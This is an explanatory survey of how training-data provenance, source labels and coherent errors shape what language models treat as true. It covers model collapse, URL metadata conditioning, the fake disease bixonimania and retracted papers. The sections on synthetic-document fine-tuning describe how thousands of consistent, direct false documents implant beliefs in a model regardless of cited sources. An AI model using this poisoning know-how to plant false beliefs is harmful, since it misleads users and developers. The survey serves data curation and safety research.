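Even the age of a text can be hard to establish. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on books and other texts dated 1700 to 1913, but the model contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to a library catalogue that dated some journals by their first issue, so later volumes entered the training data. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription software sometimes inserted modern facts into old pages. The catalogue problem is an error in a document's recorded history, while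 the transcription problem is a loss of integrity.

Arnett and colleagues propose cleaning up historical text by scoring it for violence and several kinds of prejudice. They trained their own classifier because an existing one, built for web text, gave high scores to passages with many capital letters or words like "army". Mildly offensive passages would get a warning, and a language model would rewrite the worst. The rewritten passages might be better training material, but they would no longer be what the original author wrote. The advice to take mercury would probably remain unchanged because it isn't offensive.

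### Human-written text and model collapse

Some curators want to exclude text written by AI. Kandpal and colleagues did so because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. A more common reason is to avoid model collapse, a term researchers introduced in 2023 for the damage that can result when models learn from other models' output.

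In the argument, a model trained on human text generates a new corpus, a second model trains only on that corpus and generates another, and so on. Each corpus is a finite sample, so rare things drop out by chance. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents and a model generates 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. The next model has no way to learn it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simplified statistical model that this process leads to collapse if each generation's output completely replaces the real data.

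In practice, people don't delete the old web when a new model comes out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple model, linear regression, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times as large as after the first. If the original data and all later output are kept, the error after n rounds is instead multiplied by

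1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally does worse than one trained on the same amount of real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible, because an error can stop growing and still be larger than it would have been with only real data. Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a review that found eight definitions, one of which counts any increase in error. *Position* (2025) adds that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to avoid collapse in some settings, but not always necessary.

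Model collapse is a good reason to preserve human text and to record which documents came from a model, but it doesn't show that human text is true. In research on collapse, "error" means a departure from the real data, even where the real data is wrong. If 10% of human-written pages on a subject repeat a myth, a model that reproduces those pages perfectly hasn't collapsed, and it repeats the myth 10% of the time.

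Human authorship could still be useful evidence of accuracy if people made fewer mistakes than AI systems on a particular kind of claim. That is a question of source reliability, and answering it would require checking a sample of claims from both. A human-only filter would have excluded the Sun-Times reading list, assuming it could recognise the AI-generated part. It would also have excluded an accurate AI-written summary of a train timetable, while keeping the Donation of Constantine, which a person forged.

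The permission and authorship filters can also work against each other. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues point out that misinformation sites rarely block crawlers and that some may already consist of AI-generated text. A developer who honours opt-outs could therefore lose human journalism and keep machine-written falsehoods. Relying on old books avoids this problem, since everything in a library from 1930 has a human author and an expired US copyright, but such a library lacks later discoveries such as the structure of DNA.

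## How source labels affect what a model learns

Instead of removing a doubtful page or treating it like any other, developers can label it with its source, such as a web address, in the hope that the model will learn to give more weight to reliable sources. Experiments with artificial labels show that this can happen, at least on a small scale. But changing the names and institutions in realistic false documents made little difference to what a model learned to treat as true.

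### Random tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned an open 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on documents about famous people, whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Some documents were definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra according to the source "qwerty". Other documents asked and answered questions about an alias, such as what xyz did for a living. The source tags were random six-character strings, so the model had no prior information about them.

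The first stage of training used definitions of aliases, each marked with one of two tags, and questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For instance, a definition with the unreliable tag might give "abc" as an alias for Socrates, while the answers about "abc" described someone who lived in the United Kingdom.

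The second stage contained only definitions, for new aliases and other people. It included no answers to compare them with, so the tag was the model's only hint about whether to rely on a definition.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. The model got more answers right for aliases that had appeared under the reliable tag. The paper calls the differences "small but significant" and shows their size only in graphs. The results are averages over 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases.

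The model had learned to predict the definitions equally well under both tags. It had in effect memorised both sets, but it made less use of those with the unreliable tag when it answered questions.

In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often each tag was right. When both were right half the time, the tag made no difference, which is consistent with Bayes' rule because the tags then carried no information about accuracy. The tag's effect grew as the tags became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag only 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's few wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's few right ones, even though the training data included answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. The false definitions benefited from their source's good record, much as the invented novels did from the Sun-Times's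 reputation.

#### The unseen tag

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They write that they are unsure why. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on aliases with the reliable tag.

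The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag and gained little extra confidence in the reliable one. That would explain why the reliable tag had no advantage over an unknown one, but not why it did worse.

#### Model size and format

The effect first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can detect a conflict between a definition and an answer only if it has already learned something about the person. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that the definition with the unreliable tag was wrong about "abc".

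The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, with questions about films and books, and in an image classifier where a pattern of pixels served as the tag. But on the test that asked for names, it disappeared unless the person's name came last in the definition. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

#### How a tag could change learning

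Each training document slightly changes the model's weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that, after the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag moves the weights in nearly the same direction as the matching questions and answers would, so learning the definition also improves the answers. When they measured these directions, they found more similarity for the reliable tag. They don't know what causes this, although the effect shrank when the model processed more documents at a time, as one theory about training predicts.

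A different explanation is that the model stores each claim's tag and uses it when answering questions. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity as the model answered. The classifier failed with the standard format but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. In the standard experiment, the source probably affected how the model learned a claim without leaving a record that the model could use later. A developer who wants a model to name its sources would need another method.

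In the experiment, a tag counted as "reliable" if its definitions agreed with the rest of the training data, whether or not that data was true. A source that repeated a popular myth could gain the same advantage if many other documents assumed the myth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn about this, giving conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as examples. Errors that are consistent across documents are therefore a particular danger for any method that lets a model work out which sources to rely on.

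### Web addresses as labels

A web corpus already contains a natural source label, the address of each page. Gao and colleagues tested whether models learn faster when given this label. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document and trained the model to predict only the document's text. They left the addresses out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

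A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. An otherwise identical model trained without addresses averaged 55.7%, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Including addresses therefore reduced the data needed to reach that score by a third. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but when they repeated the last part of one run with different data, the average changed by about 0.1 points.

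The method worked just as well when Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, which still showed which documents came from the same site but removed the familiar names. Topic labels written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, averaging 56.6%. These results suggest that the method does not depend on the model learning that Wikipedia is more dependable than a gossip site.

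Gao and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The model may learn which groups of documents are useful and give them priority, as in the experiment with random tags. Or it may better organise what it learns when it knows which documents belong together, without learning anything about their quality. The second explanation fits the results for topics more easily, because a topic label doesn't identify a source.

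#### Invented addresses

After training, Gao and colleagues also put web addresses in front of test questions. They made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a test of common knowledge. This raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, but hardly affected the standard model, which went from 55.7% to 55.8%.

Real web addresses could make a bigger difference. On common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7% when the prompt had no address, 60.9% when it had the address of the trivia website Fact Monster, and 53.6% when it had the address of 4chan. A Wikipedia address also made the model less likely to produce offensive text.

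The invented addresses had no track record, so the model presumably responded to words in them such as "fact" and "quiz", which also occur in the names of real quiz sites. An address can therefore work as a source cue even when it doesn't identify a real source.

### Which labels help

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared web addresses with other labels by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The labelled models saw labels on 90% of the text. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average that a model trained without labels reached at 100 billion. Labels for educational quality, or for topic and format, gave no such advantage.

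The quality labels were FineWeb-Edu's scores rounded to whole numbers, which left only three labels. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) also tried the scores to one decimal place, and the model trained with these also matched the standard model after 60 billion tokens. More detailed descriptions of topic and format helped too. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after the full 100 billion tokens.

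| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Educational quality, rounded to 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6% |
| Educational quality, to one decimal place | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, from fixed lists | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3% |
| Five meaningless symbols, the same for every document | 47.1% |

*Beyond URLs* (Fan et al.) concludes that labels have to be fine-grained to help. This makes sense if the benefit comes from grouping similar documents, since three quality levels give only three groups. But FineWeb-Edu's score doesn't measure accuracy, so its success as a label isn't evidence that the model learned which pages were accurate.

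The last row of the table is harder to explain by grouping, because every document had the same symbols. They still produced about 40% of the improvement that came from web addresses. Fan and colleagues found that the model used the symbols differently depending on the document's quality, so it had apparently learned some distinctions on its own. Some of the benefit of a label may therefore not come from information about the source.

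Adding more labels didn't always help. A model given both the address and the detailed quality score learned faster at first, but by the end of training it was no better than the standard model. In the earlier study, adding the rounded quality score to the address lowered the average score from 47.8% to 46.1%, below the score with no label.

Web addresses help partly because they contain clues about the text. If an address ends in "wiki/Bill_Gates", a model can easily predict that the name Bill Gates will appear. Fan and colleagues call this a copying effect, and it makes a model appear to learn quickly even when it is only repeating words from the address. Copying doesn't account for all of the improvement on benchmarks, however. The site's name alone raised the average score to 47.2%, and the rest of the address alone raised it to 46.9%.

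The evidence for the basic method is also less consistent than these results suggest. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues tried to reproduce Gao and colleagues' method and found no improvement. They say differences in the data, models or testing software might be responsible.

### When labels make a model worse

Training with full web addresses helped only when the prompt included five worked examples before the question. Without the examples, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the standard model.

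In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem with artificial languages whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence of symbols followed one of 32 grammars, each built by choosing between two sets of rules five times. Half of the training sequences had a label, which could reveal some or all of these choices. They then gave the models the beginning of a sequence without a label and measured how often the models completed it grammatically.

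| Choices that the label revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when the prompt was five symbols long. They recovered with longer prompts, and those trained with one or three choices in the label overtook the model trained without labels. The most detailed label gave no clear advantage at any prompt length.

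Higuchi and colleagues explain the result by dividing prediction into two parts. If nobody supplies the label, a model has to consider every label that the prompt might have had:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(label | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, label)

The sum runs over all possible labels. Training with labels helps a model learn the last term, how text continues once the label is known, but gives it less practice at the term before it, guessing the label from the prompt. A long prompt contains enough clues to make the guess easy. When the prompt had only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels guessed the grammar no better than chance, although the model trained without labels could often identify it.

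Source labels could cause a similar problem, although artificial grammars are much simpler than the web. Suppose a model learns that medical journals and joke forums answer questions about drug doses differently, and it can usually tell them apart by their web addresses. A user who types a short question without an address gives the model few clues about which kind of answer to produce. The addresses would have helped the model separate good information from bad during training, but not in ordinary use.

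### Better scores and truer answers

These pretraining studies measured how quickly models learned and how well they did on benchmarks. None of them planted false claims under different labels to see which ones a model would treat as true. A label that helps a model learn a website's contents could equally help it learn the website's mistakes.

TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used, comes closer to measuring truth because it tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The table compares TruthfulQA scores with the average across all ten, for models trained on the same corpus.

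| Model size | Average without addresses | Average with addresses | TruthfulQA without addresses | TruthfulQA with addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 51.5% | 51.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7% | 56.7% | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion | 59.2% | 59.8% | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion | 57.8% | 58.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% |

Addresses raised the average score at every model size but lowered the TruthfulQA score at three of the four sizes. The declines are small enough to be chance, since Gao and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions per test. But addresses raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score when they trained it on two other corpora, in one case from 32.0% to 39.5%. Overall, there is no consistent sign that addresses made the models more or less truthful.

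The same data show that a general benchmark average can hide a decline in TruthfulQA score. As the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model's training increased from 16 billion to 160 billion tokens, its average rose from 48.7% to 55.7%, while its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2%.

#### Steering with a label

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues show more directly that a label can change how a text sounds without making it true. They calculated the model's score for each possible next word twice, once with a label and once without, and combined the two:

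score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

If γ is 0, the label has no effect. If γ is 1, the model uses the label normally, and larger values exaggerate its influence.

The model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry" when it was given a label for a personal fashion blog and γ was set to 4. Few people would expect accurate Roman history from such a label, so this is mostly a funny example of how strong steering can be.

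The results with reputable source labels are more worrying. Given the web address of The New York Times and the words "Paris is known for", the model produced a numbered list that called Paris "the largest city in Europe". Fan and colleagues describe this continuation as factual and formal, but Istanbul, Moscow and London are all larger. Given the address of a medical news site, the model credited Paris with the discovery of insulin and the X-ray. Researchers in Toronto discovered insulin, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the X-ray in Würzburg.

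A language model graded 50 continuations on health and gave those steered by the medical site's address an average of 8.70 out of 10, up from 8.19 without steering. But the grade combined correctness with coherence, reasonableness and relevance, so a continuation could score higher by sounding more like medical writing. The models that wrote the continuations were also small, and a larger one would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

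### False documents with credible names

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured belief in false claims much more directly in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented documents that all treat a claim as true. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. A language model wrote imitation news articles, textbooks and academic papers that took the higher temperature for granted. For each false claim, Slocum and colleagues generally fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages.

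The researchers used varied questions to test whether the model believed the claims. For the cake claim, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and they used another model to argue against the claim over several rounds.

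Across 24 false claims, the models usually applied what they had learned and defended it under pressure. They held claims that contradicted basic knowledge less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, rather than the real inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

#### Changing the apparent source

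Slocum and colleagues knew of the experiment with random tags and wanted to find out whether credible-looking sources would make a false claim more convincing. They had a language model rewrite the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible:

- replacing the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones
- replacing them with other believable but fictional ones
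- removing all affiliations and other signs of credibility
- replacing technical language with everyday language

The first three changes had no clear effect on how strongly the model came to believe the claim. A false document that cited a famous university was about as effective as one that cited no source.

Rewriting the documents in everyday language reduced the model's belief somewhat on some tests. Professional style may be a more important source cue than a name, but Slocum and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation. The rewriting changed much more of the text than swapping names did, and often made the documents more generic. The largest drop was on a test that used highly technical language, so the model may simply have had less practice with the relevant terms.

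#### Consistency and directness

Other changes to the documents mattered much more. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, mentioned the false claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of being artificial, such as "[Name Here]". They then had a language model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story, or having them state the claim more clearly and directly, substantially increased belief in the claim. Making them more realistic helped much less.

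Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions they used to generate them. Models trained on less varied documents answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well, but were much less likely to apply it to related problems. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most.

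These findings suggest that curators can't rely on a model to ignore false pages from obscure websites. At least in this setting, thousands of pages that agreed with one another and stated the claim plainly were effective without respected names.

### Why the two results differ

The source affected what the model learned in the experiment with random tags, but changing the source had no clear effect in the experiment with false documents. Nobody has directly tested why the results differ, so the explanations here are inferred from how the experiments worked.

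The most plausible explanation is that a label matters only if it has predicted something in the training data. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data, thousands of questions and answers showed whether each tag marked correct definitions. When the tag stopped predicting which definitions were right, its effect vanished. Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning data didn't include documents in which famous institutions were right and fictional ones were wrong, so it gave the model no reason to treat the names differently.

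The model had already read a large part of the web, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn how reliable documents that name famous universities and laboratories are. But those names also appear in hoaxes, novels, advertisements and bad summaries of research. If an article that mentions Harvard is only slightly more likely to be accurate than one that doesn't, the name should have little influence. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that models ignore sources in general. Anyone can name an institution in a document, whereas a web address or a verified signature is harder to fake and might be a better guide to accuracy.

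The number of documents may also have hidden an effect of source credibility. Suppose a model treated each document as independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for an unknown institution and 1.2 for a famous one. Starting from a probability of 50%, three documents would raise it to 57% for the unknown institution and 63% for the famous one. After 100 documents, both probabilities would be above 99.9%, too close for a test to distinguish. Real models don't necessarily follow this rule, but with 40,000 documents for a single claim, credibility may have had little left to add. By contrast, in the experiment with random tags, each new alias had just one definition, which the model saw ten times.

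The random tags were also easier to recognise than the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents. Each tag was the same six characters at the start of every definition from that source. The names varied and were scattered through the text, so a model would have had to learn that hundreds of them all indicated credibility. Slocum and colleagues also put an identical marker in front of every synthetic document, whichever names it contained. That marker may have signalled that the documents belonged together more strongly than the names signalled that they came from different sources.

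The two results may not conflict, since a small effect of credibility would be consistent with both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small difference by averaging over many runs, while Slocum and colleagues reported finding no strong effects.

An experiment could separate these explanations by first giving fictional but realistic laboratories a track record. Researchers could train a model on documents in which some laboratories are consistently right and others consistently wrong, then have both kinds make new false claims in 10 to 10,000 documents. If track record matters, the model should be more likely to treat the reliable laboratories' claims as true, at least when there are few documents. If repetition overwhelms the source, that advantage should shrink as the number of documents grows.

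## False claims that survive filtering by origin and quality

Removing spam, opted-out websites and badly written pages still leaves false claims in a corpus, because some of them appear in well-written documents from reputable sources. Examples include an invented eyelid disease, retracted papers and false advice in hospital notes. In small experiments, models favoured the right answer over scattered mistakes, but usually not over mistakes that followed a consistent rule.

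### Scattered and coherent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems to find out which errors a model ignores. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The training data contained nothing else, so the models had no other evidence about which solution was right.

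In one corpus, each wrong solution contained a random error, while in another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The second corpus is a small-scale example of coherent error, as when a hundred websites all describe the same nonexistent novel.

#### Measuring a preference for the right answer

Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Krestnikov argues that this comparison is biased. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong answer. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any single wrong one, although the wrong answers together are just as probable.

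Krestnikov's alternative adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

The model in the example gets a share of exactly 50%, no matter how many wrong answers there are. Only a share above 50% indicates a preference for the correct answer.

| Model size | Random errors: correct answer wins the one-to-one comparison | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share |
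|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million parameters | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer. This preference is real but modest, and far weaker than the one-to-one comparison made it look. The figure was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second corpus of problems.

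Small models assign some probability to answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they were more likely to give wrong answers from the training data than correct ones. In a related test where the training data contained no wrong answers, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

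With coherent errors, no model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the false one more than half the time. The shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

#### Outnumbered answers

The two kinds of error also had different effects when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct answer a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. The model did not discount coherent errors in this way. It preferred the false solution in 72% of one-to-one comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

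Krestnikov also used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, consistently replacing names in half of the training text so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. The rest of the evidence comes from mathematics.

#### Errors that a model can predict

In later experiments, Krestnikov used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the corpora differed in the method for selecting which one to include.

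The correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% when the choice was random. It fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn. The share stayed close to 50% for patterns that depended on two or three digits, which were harder to learn.

A share below 50% doesn't mean that the models had adopted the false pattern as the truth. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected. The low share came from the other wrong answers. Krestnikov's saved results can't show whether the models had shifted towards the false pattern or were just less confident in the correct answer.

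#### The withdrawn explanation

Krestnikov originally suspected that data compression explained the preference for correct answers. A model can solve thousands of problems with one correct rule, but it has to memorise random errors one at a time. A consistent false rule is about as easy to store as the correct one, so compression would favour neither.

Two experiments seemed to support this explanation only because of the biased comparison. In one, Krestnikov replaced a single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem. The correct answer's success in one-to-one comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its share barely changed (47.9% to 47.8%). In the other, false rules that required the model to store more numbers did no worse once the share included every possible wrong answer. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim to have shown that compression is the mechanism, and now treats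 compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

Consistency can't be the whole explanation either. One false rule added the same amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the other steps correct. The right answer still had the larger share, at 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model.

These models were tiny by current standards and had no information beyond their corpora. A large model might reject a false rule because it conflicts with thousands of other statements in its training data, much as Slocum and colleagues' models could still recognise the inverse cube law of gravity as false. Even so, the results give curators a reason to worry more about mistakes repeated in the same form across many pages than about isolated ones. Filtering for fluent writing or well-known publishers doesn't distinguish between the two.

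### Bixonimania, an invented disease

An invented disease is a harder case than Krestnikov's problems, because at first nobody has published the correct answer. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up bixonimania, a disease that supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light. They wanted to see whether chatbots would filter out misinformation. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted online before journal review) about it in early 2024.

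Both preprints contain many signs that they are fake. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) describes software that detects the disease with 92% accuracy, but also states that "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at The Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise, and credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and sorts them into skin types such as Q and Z, although the scale it names has six types, numbered I to VI.

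Both preprints also define blue light as having wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that is mostly green, yellow and red. A reader could notice this error without specialist knowledge of eyelids.

The fiction is much less obvious in the abstracts. Neither includes a statement that the research is made up, although the second mentions skin types Q and Z. A person or program that read only the abstract, or a short passage from elsewhere in the paper, could easily mistake the research for real.

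#### Checks that the preprints would pass

Both preprints had DOIs. The first was Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), whose first author's full name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". Its DOI correctly identified a paper that the server had posted on 26 April 2024.

| Check | Result for the first preprint |
|---|---|
| Does it have a DOI? | Yes |
| Does its licence allow reuse? | Yes, under a Creative Commons licence |
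| Is it written like a research paper? | Mostly, with an abstract, methods, results and references |
| Has a journal reviewed it? | No, and the page says so |
| Do its authors and their university exist? | No |
| Does the disease exist? | No, and the text says so |

A corpus builder can automate the first four checks, but the last two require someone to look up the university, or at least read the paper.

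Rejecting everything without peer review would have excluded the preprints but not their claim about bixonimania. In November 2024 the peer-reviewed medical journal Cureus published a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

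Cureus retracted the study in March 2026. The false sentence was a small part of a long article with real authors, conventional methods and many statements about other causes of dark circles. The article would probably have passed a quality filter that gave it a single score. The citation also made the provenance look better, because a reader could now trace the disease to a peer-reviewed journal as well as a preprint.

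#### Live search and training

Chatbots were soon describing bixonimania as real. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, but others were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids.

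Osmanovic Thunström describes the project as a way to show students how text passes from the web into a language model. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she emphasises Common Crawl but also mentions that chatbots take information from the internet in real time. If a search system found the preprint and passed it to a model, the answer might disappear as soon as the preprint did, but a claim learned from Common Crawl during training could remain in the model's weights.

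The timing suggests that at least the earliest answers came from live search. Heilig reports in *BIXONIMANIA & CO* that the AI search engine Perplexity was describing the disease's prevalence on 27 April 2024, one day after the first preprint appeared. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* reports that Perplexity says it draws its content from the web in real time. The blog posts were several weeks older, but that would still have been very little time to collect them, train a model and release it.

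ChatGPT's answers probably didn't come from training either. When Virtualization Review (2024) questioned the paid version in May, the chatbot's replies gave its knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and stated that it could search the internet. Models can be wrong about their own cutoffs, but if this date was right, training ended before the team had published anything about bixonimania. ChatGPT may also have treated the disease as real when a user named it.

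The 2024 answers are therefore good evidence that chatbots repeated false documents they could find online, but weak evidence that training had led any model to treat bixonimania as real. According to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT might still have suggested the disease in 2025, and by then a newer model could have learned about it in training. A researcher would have to turn off web search to test whether a model treats the disease as real because of its training.

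Osmanovic Thunström also thinks the Cureus article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe a comparison of answers before and after its publication. Such a comparison would have to allow for changes to the chatbots over the same months.

### Retracted papers

The server withdrew the second preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), on 10 April 2026. Its page now has a notice about "fabricated and non-authentic content" in place of the paper. A copy saved before that date has the whole trial and no notice. The DOI is the same, so a curator who has only the saved copy and its DOI can't tell that the preprint was withdrawn without looking up the DOI again.

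Journals often publish a retraction as a separate document. Aldosari's *Retraction* (2024), a notice about a hernia case report in Cureus, has its own DOI and a one-sentence abstract that gives the retracted article's DOI. Someone who follows the original DOI to the publisher's website can normally see that the article was retracted. But a training corpus may contain the article without the notice, or contain both with nothing to connect them. If the cleaning software removes DOIs or discards very short documents, the connection is lost.

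Curators can check a database for retractions. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2024) counted more than 48,000 in the Retraction Watch Database, which is now part of Crossref. Matching a corpus against the database is fairly easy if the curator has kept each paper's DOI, but it has to be repeated because journals retract papers years after publishing them. Matching also can't find copies of the same claim in news articles, blogs or other papers.

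A retraction also does not always mean that a paper's claims are false. In the same week, Retraction Watch reported that Cureus had retracted a paper for plagiarism, but a plagiarised paper can contain many true statements. The bixonimania citation in the Cureus study is likewise weak evidence about whether its authors measured their 250 patients correctly.

Retraction notices sometimes cite missing records even when the claim is plainly false. Retraction Watch (2025) covered a case report of "ectopia cordis interna", or tin man syndrome, a condition that originated as an April Fools' joke. According to the retraction notice, the authors could not provide the necessary documents, which cast doubt on the report's credibility. In Duranti's terms, this was a finding that the record was unreliable. Establishing that the disease was invented required separate knowledge of the joke.

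Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then asked it ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive.

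Some of those positive answers may have been correct, since retracted articles also contain true claims. The missing warnings are clearer evidence of a problem, although the model is small and dates from 2024. An assessment based only on an article's text will miss a later retraction.

### False advice in hospital notes

A false claim can also borrow credibility from the kind of document it appears in. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested this in The Lancet Digital Health by giving language models medical misinformation and recording whether they accepted it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release, describes three kinds of material:

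- real hospital discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added
- common health myths from Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked

One altered discharge summary included advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms, and several models accepted it. Overall, the models accepted false information about 32% of the time, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. The rate was almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit myths.

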